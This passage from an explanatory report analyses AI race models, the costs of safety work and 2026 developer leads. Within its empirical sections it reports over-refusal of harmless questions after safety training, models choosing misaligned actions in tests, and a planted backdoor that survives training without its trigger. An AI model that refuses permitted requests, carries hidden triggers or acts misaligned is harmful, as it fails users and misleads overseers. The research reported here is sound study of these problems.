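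Companies may be able to share a measure of progress that reveals less. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published the company's record of *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. He proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough. His proposal resembles a safety threshold that companies could check.

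Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by citing Anthropic's own record, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit while advancing quickly in that stage. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how companies divide their computing power and how much of their research is done by AI, which might reveal a race before it produced a finished model.

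## Which kind of safety progress: cheaper, more effective, or also better-performing

Faster safety progress and a lower level of danger had opposite effects on restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so the effect of a new technique depends on which of the two it changes. Techniques also differ in what they offer the developer that adopts them. The AI programming agent from the earlier example stops for a person's approval and finishes 80 jobs a day, while a careless version finishes 100.

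Researchers might make the careful agent *cheaper*, so that it catches the same mistakes but finishes 95 jobs instead of 80. They might make it *more effective*, so that it still finishes 80 jobs but catches twice as many mistakes. Or they might make it *better-performing*, so that it finishes 120 jobs, more than the careless version. This could happen if the agent learned what its users wanted from people's corrections.

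A company that cared only about sales would still choose the careless agent over the first two. It would adopt the better-performing one at once, but would then be selling a more powerful system than any before it.

### When cheaper and more effective amount to the same thing

Suppose a round of safety testing costs $1 million and finds ten serious faults. Researchers might halve its price or develop a test that finds twenty faults for the same money. Either way, the average cost of finding a fault falls from $100,000 to $50,000. A developer that can buy as much testing as it likes faces the same choice in both cases, provided a second round of the cheaper test finds ten new faults.

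The two improvements have different effects when a lower price doesn't lead a developer to test more. A company that always runs one round of tests saves $500,000 with the cheaper test but finds the same ten faults, whereas the more effective test finds ten more. Even if the company runs the old test twice for the same money, it won't find a fault that the test can't detect.

A lower price can also apply to something that developers use for performance as well as safety. Computing power is the main example, and Jensen and colleagues express its two uses in a pair of formulas:

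safety = A × S^a / p^τ

p = B × R^b

*S* is the computing power the developer uses for safety, *R* is the computing power it uses for performance, and *p* is the resulting performance. Safety is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so a value of 5 means five to one, or a risk of one in six. *A* measures how effective safety work is, *B* measures how effective performance work is, and *τ* measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. The exponents *a* and *b* show how quickly safety and performance rise with extra computing power.

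In these formulas, halving the price of computing power for safety alone has the same effect as multiplying *A* by 2^a, or 1.41 if *a* is 0.5. Halving the price of all computing power has the same effect as multiplying *A* by 2^(a − τb), because developers also buy more performance. If *a* and *b* are 0.5 and *τ* is 2, that factor is 0.71, so halving the price has the same effect on risk as making all safety work 29% less effective.

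The outcome is better when *τ* is low. The table gives the equilibrium for two identical developers when *a*, *b* and *τ* are all 0.5, either developer can cause a disaster, and each would lose as much from a disaster as it would gain from winning.

| Change | Risk of disaster once developers adjust |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| All computing power at half price | 28% |
| Computing power for safety at half price | 26% |
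| Safety work twice as effective | 21% |

If the developers kept their spending the same after safety work became twice as effective, the risk would fall to 17%. Instead, they spend about 25% less on safety and 50% more on performance, which adds back 4 percentage points of risk. In the two-developer example, competition cancelled the whole reduction in risk. It cancels less here partly because performance costs money, so danger is not the only thing that limits how much performance the developers pursue.

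### Subsidising the careful developer

A government or a chip supplier could also lower the price of computing power for one developer but not its rivals. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer makes a disaster arbitrarily unlikely. The rivals can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can use its cheap computing power for safety. This holds only if the developer wants performance just to beat its rivals. If it also values a more powerful system for its own sake, it may keep increasing performance.

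Few governments could afford a subsidy that large, and a smaller one can raise the risk. In some of the paper's examples, which halve one developer's price, subsidising the less careful developer is safer than subsidising the more careful one. If the more careful developer gets the subsidy, its rival may cut corners to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for the extra danger. If the subsidy goes to the rival instead, the rival has less need to cut corners, and the careful developer won't sacrifice much safety to compete.

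Whether this happens depends partly on why a developer is careful. One possible reason is that it believes safety takes a lot of work. Subsidising such a developer is better than subsidising its rival if the rival thinks safety is almost effortless and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. It may not be better if the rival is only somewhat less careful, or if either developer can cause a disaster. A developer may instead be careful because it expects to lose more from a disaster. Subsidising that developer is worse than subsidising its rival when either developer can cause a disaster and *τ* is low.

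Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many combinations of settings, but did not prove that they always hold. A plain-language summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety. It suggests giving a discount only to developers that pass a safety audit, which would make the subsidy harder to spend on speed.

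### Safety that extends what a system can do

The trade-off between safety and performance can also disappear. Jensen and colleagues mention self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were safe as well as capable. When a safety improvement makes the product better, competition pushes developers to adopt it, but it may also let them build systems they could not build before.

The reckless pair in the two-developer example shows how this can increase risk. Each developer pushed to the performance boundary, at 1, and added a risk of 10%. Suppose a technique cuts the risk per unit of push by 20%, from 0.1 to 0.08, but also extends the boundary by 50%, to 1.5. Both developers would like to push to about 3.1, so they go as far as the new boundary allows. Each then adds a risk of 0.08 × 1.5, or 12%, which is 20% more than before.

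If the boundary had stayed at 1, the technique would have cut each developer's risk to 8%. With a 20% cut in the risk per unit, the developers are in more danger if the boundary moves by more than 25%. If it moves by 50%, the technique has to cut the risk per unit by more than a third to make them safer.

The careful pair pushed only 0.25 and had no use for a more distant boundary, so each takes the usual 2.5% risk before and after the boundary moves. Reckless companies can therefore lose the most from research that also makes systems more capable, even though they stood to gain the most from ordinary safety research. Modeling Cooperation expected reckless companies to still give back less of the gain than careful ones, but here that holds only if the boundary moves by less than 25%.

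### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements, is the best-known case of alignment research that improved a product. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, whose success in late 2022 drew a lot of money and attention to AI. People in AI safety then argued over whether developing RLHF had been a mistake.

*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defends work on RLHF, much of which Christiano did at OpenAI. Christiano argued that researchers need to put simple alignment methods into practice before they can study how those methods fail. Some more ambitious proposals also build on RLHF, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

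Christiano also thought RLHF had done little to speed up AI, because it was "just not that important to the bottom line" at the time. Companies could get nearly the same results by training models to imitate good answers, and they would have adopted RLHF eventually. Holding it back might only have delayed when people noticed how capable the models were, and progress might then have been faster.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, which had attracted much less attention. The critic added that ChatGPT, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, and that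 the public would soon have discovered what such models could do.

They partly agreed on the numbers. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted this was plausible and estimated that AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The critic thought the harm was greater, because money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly towards artificial general intelligence than most AI spending did.

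Weeks later, the critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as a test of whether imitation could replace RLHF. The critic called Sydney "economically unviable" because it behaved so badly. But the comparison depended on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF.

Another commenter objected to Christiano's argument on the grounds that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers did little good by developing it, as well as little harm. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, still matters. This applies to both the benefits and the harms, so the dispute is about whether earlier experience with RLHF reduced the danger by more than a few weeks' acceleration increased it. The reduction is much harder to estimate than the increase.

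Later evidence favours the critics on the commercial value of RLHF. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that leading companies adopted it because they could not compete without it, and probably not out of concern about catastrophe. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews earlier experiments, including a 2022 study in which RLHF lowered the test scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but raised those of models with 13 billion and 52 billion. None of this shows how much later RLHF would have arrived without the safety researchers.

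One hope raised in the discussion under *The case for a negative alignment tax* is that researchers will find more techniques so useful that even "greedy capitalists" have to adopt them. Such techniques would reach the companies least willing to pay for safety, which are also the most likely to use all of the extra performance.

### What safety costs in current models

Recent experiments measure how safety training affects reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. One version used immediate refusals, and the other used refusals that followed lengthy reasoning. The training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so almost all of the burden it added was lost performance.

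Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid that loss in *SAVeR2*. Their method rewards a model for recognising harmful requests as it reasons and for giving an answer that fits its reasoning. When a training step towards safety would make the model worse at ordinary problems, the method removes the conflicting part of the step. They compared it with older methods, including STAR-1, on a model with 7 billion parameters.

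| Safety training | Safety result | Average score on ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, immediate refusals | Harmful answers fall from 60.4% to 0.8% | Falls from 63.4 to 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues, reasoned refusals | Harmful answers fall from 60.4% to 30.8% | Falls from 63.4 to 56.3 |
| STAR-1, tested by Sun and colleagues | Safety score rises from 44.0 to 82.8 | Falls from 65.5 to 61.5 |
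| SAVeR2 | Safety score rises from 44.0 to 92.8 | Falls from 65.5 to 64.8 |

The two experiments used different models and tests, so the fairest comparison is between the last two rows. SAVeR2 is both cheaper and more effective than STAR-1, since it gives more safety and lowers performance by 0.7 points instead of 4. Sun and colleagues also applied SAVeR2 to a model with 671 billion parameters, whose score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

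Ordinary tests miss part of the tax, however, because they contain few questions that sound dangerous. Sun and colleagues also asked harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused about 5% of them, but the version whose scores appear in the table refused 48%. Extra training on harmless questions reduced this to 22% but also slightly lowered the safety score. A company whose customers often ask about medicines or computer security might consider these refusals a serious drawback.

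Safety training can also make models less helpful when they don't refuse. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four safety-trained models with versions altered to remove their tendency to refuse. They asked both versions harmless but sensitive-sounding questions in six languages, and an AI judge chose the more helpful answer. Even when both versions answered, the safety-trained models often gave less practical and less complete information. The loss of helpfulness was usually greater in languages other than English. One model, Qwen3, seemed to lose little in some languages, but its safety training was failing to take effect there.

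A low tax can therefore be a sign that a technique isn't working. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added invented documents about well-behaved AI to the initial training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. After further training, and when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, these models chose the misaligned action in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 34% for models that had not seen the documents. They averaged 45% on seven ordinary tests, compared with 49% for the other models.

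OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to repeat this with a larger reasoning model and some of the same documents. The model lost no measurable ability in science or coding. It did better on multiple-choice questions like those in the original experiment, but the benefit mostly did not carry over to realistic conversations and tasks, where the model was not consistently safer than one trained on stories about badly behaved AI.

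Another OpenAI experiment comes closer to safety progress that also improves performance. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained two models with equal computing power. For one, they replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. That model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour and significantly worse on three, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. It also gave better answers on nine of ten health and mental-health tests, an improvement that users would notice. But the 53 tests don't measure skill at coding or mathematics, where the loss of ordinary training would be most likely to show.

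Taken at face value, these measurements suggest that safety training is mainly becoming cheaper and more effective, at least against failures researchers can already test for. The evidence that it also improves systems' performance is weaker, and none of the experiments shows a new technique extending what the most powerful systems can do, the way RLHF arguably did.

The research itself is getting cheaper too. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery, in small models. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. On all seven failures for which experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans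 had no chance to test and refine their ideas. The agents' methods also had to pass a check on general ability, but it rejected only losses too large to be explained by chance, so it could have missed small ones.

If similar agents also make capability research cheaper, they affect risk much as cheaper compute does. In Jensen and colleagues' formulas, keeping safety constant requires safety compute to grow in proportion to performance compute raised to the power τb/a. If that exponent is below 1, safety takes a shrinking share of the budget as systems improve, and making both kinds of work cheaper lowers risk. Making both cheaper raises risk if the exponent is above 1.

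Canale estimates a similar exponent for several kinds of safety work as models grow. The computing power needed to make text classifiers resist attacks rises with model size to the power 0.60, so a model ten times as large needs about four times as much. The exponent is about zero for correcting false answers and about 0.5 for correcting risky stated intentions, although both seem to rise towards 1 among the largest models tested. These estimates come from simple tests on open models, and Canale draws no conclusion about the most advanced systems.

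Canale also planted a *backdoor*, a bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the behaviour. When it didn't, the behaviour survived in four of the five model sizes. Making the same training cheaper would not have helped in those four, because the training still would have lacked the trigger.

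## How large a lead a developer needs to afford caution

The developers in the two-developer example were evenly matched, and so were Gan's three companies. A developer that is ahead can give up some performance for safety and still finish first. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how much it can give up. Several later models of AI races build on their model.

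### The rival's temptation

Each developer has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the developer with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety is the probability that its system works as intended. Otherwise the system causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety of 0.4 creates a 60% risk of disaster. The losers' safety has no effect, because they never get to use their systems.

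A developer's payoff is 1 if its own system succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's system succeeds, where *e* is enmity as defined in Stafford and colleagues' model. At an enmity of 0.5, a developer values a rival's success halfway between its own success and a disaster.

Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety of *s*, the rival can win only by choosing a safety just below s − Δ. It would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect (1 − e)s. Undercutting the leader therefore pays if

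s − Δ > (1 − e)s,

which rearranges to s > Δ/e. The leader can choose any safety up to Δ/e without tempting its rival, and it can be fully safe if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

When the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The rival could win by setting its own safety just under 0.2, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to it. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the rival could get almost 0.4 by undercutting it and only 0.3 by holding back, so the rival would undercut and the leader would lose the race. Both developers would prefer a fully safe leader to one with a 60% risk of disaster, but the rival can't credibly promise not to undercut a fully safe leader.

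Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the leader's safety, lead divided by enmity, with a maximum of 1. They don't give the rival's safety, but *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) puts it at 1 − *e* times the leader's. In the example, the rival's safety is 0.2, which makes the two scores equal. The leader wins ties, so it finishes first, but it would lose if it were any safer.

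Less safe equilibria also exist. If the rival chose a safety of 0.1, the leader would have to drop to 0.3 to stay in front. But at 0.1 the rival would rather lose than win, so the safest equilibrium is more plausible.

When more developers compete, the leader usually has a smaller lead. Armstrong and colleagues draw each developer's capability at random, with every value between zero and a maximum equally likely. If the maximum is 1, the average gap between the top two developers is a third when two compete and a sixth when five do. By their formula, the average risk at an enmity of 0.5 rises from 42% with two developers to 67% with five.

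### A lower price for safety

In this race, each unit of safety takes one unit off a developer's score. The model needs a small extension to show the effect of reducing this penalty. If each unit of safety instead takes off *t* units, a developer's score is its capability minus *t* times its safety.

To win, the rival now has to choose a safety Δ/t below the leader's. The cheaper safety is, the more of it the rival must give up to gain the same ground, and the more dangerous its own system becomes. The leader's safety is therefore

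Δ/(t × e), with a maximum of 1.

The table uses the same lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5.

| Price of safety (t) | Leader's safety | Performance the leader gives up | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0% |

The leader gives up 0.4 units of performance in every row. This is the fixed safety budget that Redwood Research described, except that here the size of the budget depends on the rival rather than on worried employees. Until the leader is fully safe, it uses all of the gain from better safety technology to become safer.

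To be fully cautious, a developer needs a lead equal to the price of safety times the level of enmity (t × e). At an enmity of 0.5, that lead is 0.5 at the original price and 0.25 at half price. If neither developer has a lead, both choose zero safety whatever the price, because either could win by being even slightly less safe than the other.

The effect on risk also depends on who gets the cheaper technique. If it halves the cost of safety for the leader alone, the leader's lead of 0.2 is enough for it to be fully safe. If only the rival's cost is halved, the rival can overtake with less danger to itself, so the leader has to cut its safety from 0.4 to about 0.27, and the risk rises from 60% to 73%.

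Armstrong and colleagues did not study what happens when safety takes less off every developer's score, but their results imply that this would lower risk. Halving the amount safety takes off changes the race in the same way as doubling every developer's capability, since both make safety count for less relative to capability. Armstrong and colleagues found that risk falls as capability becomes more important than risk-taking. They thought people could do little to bring this about, beyond steering research towards approaches in which developers gain little by taking risks.

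The result depends on the leader wanting performance only as a way to win. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft thesis, models the same kind of race but makes everyone richer as developers use more AI. Each unit of AI use raises consumption by about 10% and adds about 1% to the danger. The leader has to use enough AI to deter rivals from overtaking it, and it has to use more when its lead is smaller.

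In Currie's main example, a lead of 3.6 units is enough for the leader to choose the level of AI use that is best for society, which gives a 67% chance of survival. With half that lead, the chance is 25%. Halving the danger per unit of AI in Currie's formulas lowers that chance to 18%, because overtaking becomes less dangerous for the rival and the leader uses more than twice as much AI to deter it. The lead needed for the best outcome stays at about 3.6 units, whereas a lower price reduced it in the extension above.

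### Safety that every system gets for free

Some techniques might make every system a little safer without any effort from its developer. Imagine a public dataset that removes the commonest faults from any model trained on it. In a second extension of Armstrong and colleagues' race, every system has a free minimum safety of *f*, and effort fills the gap between *f* and 1:

safety = f + (1 − f) × effort

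score = capability − effort

The next table again uses a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5. It compares the risk in the safest equilibrium with the risk if the leader kept its effort at 0.4.

| Free minimum (f) | Risk if effort stayed at 0.4 | Effort the leader chooses | Risk after it adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1/6 | 50% | 0.2 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 45% | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 0.2 | 40% |

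A free minimum of one sixth raises the risk because cutting corners now reduces the rival's chance of success by less. The rival still has to make 0.2 units less effort than the leader to win, but this lowers its chance of success by less than 17 percentage points, instead of 20 without the free minimum. The leader's safety can now be at most (1 − f)Δ/e, which is a third, so the leader has to give up more safety than the technique provided.

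When *f* reaches one sixth, the rival's effort falls to zero and can't fall further. Above that point, the leader can keep its effort at 0.2, and more free safety lowers the risk. The risk returns to its original 60% when *f* is 0.25.

The rise in risk depends on how free safety combines with a developer's own work. In this extension, full safety takes a developer as much effort as before, so each point of safety above the free minimum takes more effort than before. This would fit a technique that catches the easy faults and leaves the hard ones. If the technique instead did part of the developer's work, so that each further point took the same effort as before, the risk would stay at 60% until the free minimum *f* reached 0.2, then fall to 55% at 0.25 and 30% at 0.5.

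The two kinds of technique help different races. The table gives the risk at an enmity of 0.5, with effort filling the remaining gap.

| Lead | No technique | Safety at half price | Free minimum of 0.25 | Free minimum of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% |

Evenly matched developers get the full benefit of free safety because they were making no safety effort to cut. A leader whose lead was just large enough for full caution becomes dangerous. With a free minimum of 0.25, the lead it needs to be fully safe rises from 0.5 to about 0.67.

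### When the better developer can lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the developer with the highest score always wins, however narrow the margin. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, luck also matters, and *decisiveness* measures how reliably a higher score wins. When decisiveness is 6, a developer whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time, and when it is 20, about 88% of the time. As decisiveness rises without limit, Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula for the leader's safety approaches Armstrong and colleagues'.

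Luck makes caution less of a disadvantage because a small loss of performance no longer guarantees that the rival wins. Adding the price of safety to Emery-Xu and colleagues' equations gives the following risks at an enmity of 0.5.

| Decisiveness | Lead | Risk at price 1 | Risk at price 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 33% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.2 | 28% | 1% |
| 20 | 0 | 80% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 64% | 29% |
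| Highest score always wins | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Highest score always wins | 0.2 | 60% | 20% |

Cheaper safety now helps evenly matched rivals too, so they got no benefit before because the model assumed that any advantage, however slight, is decisive. A free minimum level of safety can still raise the risk. With a decisiveness of 6 and a lead of 0.2, a free minimum of 0.25 raises it from 28% to 46%.

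Decisiveness may rise as a technology gets closer to being built. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and nobody could tell how much extra effort would help a country win. By 1942, American and British officials were much surer that a bomb was possible, and the United States sharply increased its spending on building one. If AI follows the same course, developers would need larger leads to be cautious just as their systems became most dangerous.

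### What rivals know about each other

A lead can reassure a developer only if the developer knows about it. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases, in which developers know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give these average risks for two developers whose capabilities lie between 0 and 1. The rows at half price use the first extension.

| Enmity | Price of safety | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
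|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this model, risk is always lowest when developers know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. It is less clear whether developers should know one another's capabilities or only their own. A developer that knows only its own takes large risks when it is weak, but it wins only if its rival is weaker. When developers know everyone's capabilities, two strong developers will take large risks if they are close in capability.

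Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge increases risk only in highly decisive races. In their example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is the safer arrangement when decisiveness is below 6 and the riskier one when it is above 6. Below 6, developers who discover a wide gap compete less, which reduces risk by more than the corner-cutting of those who discover a narrow gap increases it.

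The missile race of the 1950s shows the harm that secrecy can do. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately concluded that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly to catch up. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. In the space race, by contrast, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957. The United States learned that it was narrowly behind, made its own delayed programme a priority and launched a satellite four months later.

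In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find restraint easier when they see a rival's progress sooner, because they can respond to it. In Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models, developers choose their level of safety only once. Placing outside evaluators inside AI companies is therefore more likely to help if the companies can act together on the findings before the race is decided.

### A laggard with little to lose

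Under the assumptions so far, only the winner's system could cause a disaster. If the loser's system can cause one as well, a wide lead may make the leader careful but not remove the danger from its rival's system.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety matters more, partly because each developer then bears the consequences of the other's carelessness regardless of its own choices. When nobody knows anyone's capability and enmity is 0.5, developers choose a quarter less safety if the safety of both systems matters equally than if only the winner's matters.

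Stafford and colleagues find that a race with a clear leader can be more dangerous than a tie, because a trailing developer that catches up can deploy an equally powerful system more safely.

Suppose, as in the graph of this result, that the laggard's attempt has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, a 3% chance of winning and an 86% chance of failing harmlessly. A developer with the leader's knowledge can make a cautious attempt with a 1% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.6, the laggard waits, and the total risk is about 7% whether the race starts with a gap or a tie. At an enmity of 0.9, the laggard deploys, and the total risk is 41% with a gap but still about 7% with a tie.

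A laggard that is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win can still lower its expected loss by deploying. It will probably lose if it waits, and at an enmity of 0.9 losing is nearly as bad for it as a disaster. Its expected loss is 0.84 if it deploys and 0.85 if it holds back for one period, so it deploys. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) were also more inclined to choose the unsafe option when they were behind.

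If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's version is too weak to achieve much, the laggard waits and a gap is usually safer. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that other countries could end a race with a desperate laggard by helping it catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They add that reducing the enmity may work better than either.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar result for two states that can each pause or race towards superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. When the states are nearly level, both race unless they consider a catastrophe very harmful. When the gap is wider, the front-runner may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. The laggard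 also prefers to pause if a catastrophe would be harmful enough.

### The leads of 2026

By public measures, the top AI companies have almost no lead over one another. Parekh (2026), comparing Anthropic and OpenAI in *AI* on 26 November 2026, gave each company's models a score of 174 and called the two "neck and neck". In March, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 22 points separated first from fourth among Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI on a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes. In the chess rating system that inspired the leaderboard, a player rated 22 points above an opponent is expected to score about 53% of the available points.

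Leads have also become shorter. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that GPT-4 had topped Epoch's index of model capability for about a year after its release in 2023, and that no later model had stayed on top for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that first place had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with models holding it for a median of about seven weeks. A company can stay in the lead for longer than any one of its models if its own next model takes over first place.

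As a rough conversion, suppose that both the lead and the delay from full caution in Armstrong and colleagues' race are measured in weeks. At an enmity of 0.5, a developer with a seven-week lead could be fully cautious only if that delayed it by 14 weeks or less. If full caution delayed it by a year, the developer could reach a safety of about 0.27, which leaves a 73% risk. Safety researchers would have to cut that delay by almost three quarters before a seven-week lead allowed full caution. The enmity value is made up, and nobody has measured how long full caution would take.

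The lead is longer if the top companies hold back together, because the nearest rival is then whoever stays outside the arrangement. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could be outsiders. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of about four months since January 2026. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. At the same enmity, a lead of 93 days would allow a delay of about six months.

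All these figures cover only released models, not internal ones such as Anthropic's November model. If OpenAI had nothing comparable to that model, Anthropic would have more room for caution than the public scores suggest. If OpenAI had something better, Anthropic might be behind without knowing it.

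## How much of a catastrophe's cost falls on the developer

A developer with a comfortable lead may still take large risks if other people would bear most of the harm. In the two-developer example, each developer bears a share *θ* of the harm. This share affects both how much risk the developers take and whether better safety technology makes anyone safer.

### Why careless developers gain most from safety research

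With a prize *P* of 1, a harm *D* of 10 and a performance boundary at 1, developers that bear all the harm stay below the boundary, so the risk each adds remains 2.5% when *h* is halved from 0.1 to 0.05. Developers that bear only a tenth of the harm are already at the boundary, so the same change cuts the risk each adds from 10% to 5%.

Each of two identical developers adds a risk equal to the smaller of

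h and P/(4θD).

A developer takes the smaller of two risks. The first is the risk of going all the way to the boundary, and the second is the risk it would accept if there were no boundary. Research lowers the first, and making the developer bear a larger share of the harm lowers the second. Either remedy can fail to reduce the risk taken if the other risk is already smaller.

| Share of the harm each developer bears | Risk each adds when h is 0.1 | Risk each adds when h is 0.05 |
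|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 40% | 6.25% | 5% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% |

Safety research may therefore help most when companies are reckless, as Modeling Cooperation observed, but that doesn't justify recklessness. If two developers that bear a tenth of the harm had to bear all of it, their risk would fall to 2.5% without any new technology. Researchers would have to cut *h* to 0.025 to reach the same level of risk while the developers still bore only a tenth.

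But a small increase in the developers' share of the cost may not lower the risk. Raising the share from 10% to 25% leaves the risk at 10%, because the developers still want to go at least as far as the boundary. Once researchers halve *h*, the share has to rise above 50% before the risk falls.

### When only one developer bears the cost

Competing developers may face different laws, especially if they are in different countries. The next table includes a pair in which one developer bears all the harm and the other bears a tenth.

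| Who bears the harm | Total risk when h is 0.1 | Total risk when h is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Both bear all of it | 5% | 5% |
| One bears all, the other a tenth | 9.1% | 7.1% |
| Both bear a tenth | 20% | 10% |

In the mixed pair, the careful developer at first pushes 0.08 and the careless one 0.83, so the careless one wins 91% of the time. Halving *h* raises the careless developer's push to the boundary, so it can't use the rest of the improvement to push harder. The careful developer now pushes 0.41, and its chance of winning rises from 9% to 29%. Its own risk rises from 0.8% to 2.1%, but the careless developer's falls from 8.3% to 5%, so the total risk is still lower.

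A law that made only one of two careless developers bear the full harm would cut the total risk from 20% to 9.1%. It would also cut that developer's chance of winning from 50% to 9%, so a company would have a strong reason to oppose any liability law that doesn't cover its rivals.

### When companies count all the danger they create

In Gan's model, each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger it creates. Gan also works out what would happen if each company counted all the danger from its own system but still competed for the same prize.

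A company that counts a third of the danger stops slowing down when another month of industry-wide delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 8.3%. When it counts all the danger from its own system, it keeps slowing until another month would lower the hazard by only 2.75%, which equals its loss from a month's delay. Its capability research drops from 50% of its computing power to 3.1%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%. Gan's formula for arrival dates gives a takeoff period of about 37 months instead of 18.

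Gan repeats the exercise with much less danger, so that the race carries a 25% risk. The research share again falls to 3.1%, and the published figures imply a risk of about 8%. The share is the same because Gan reduces the danger at every speed by the same proportion and refits the contest so that the companies still start at 50%. The companies then slow down until a month of delay is worth a third of what it was, which happens at the same speed as before.

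If arriving early no longer helped a company win the prize, the risk at the higher level of danger would fall to 12%, far below the 33% that comes from making companies count all the danger they create. At the lower level, it would fall to about 10%, slightly above the 8% from making companies count all the danger. Whether it is better to raise a company's share of the harm or to shrink the reward for winning therefore depends on how dangerous AI is, and people disagree widely about that.

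The companies in these calculations still ignore harm to people outside the industry, so a company that bore all the harm to society would choose a risk below 33%.

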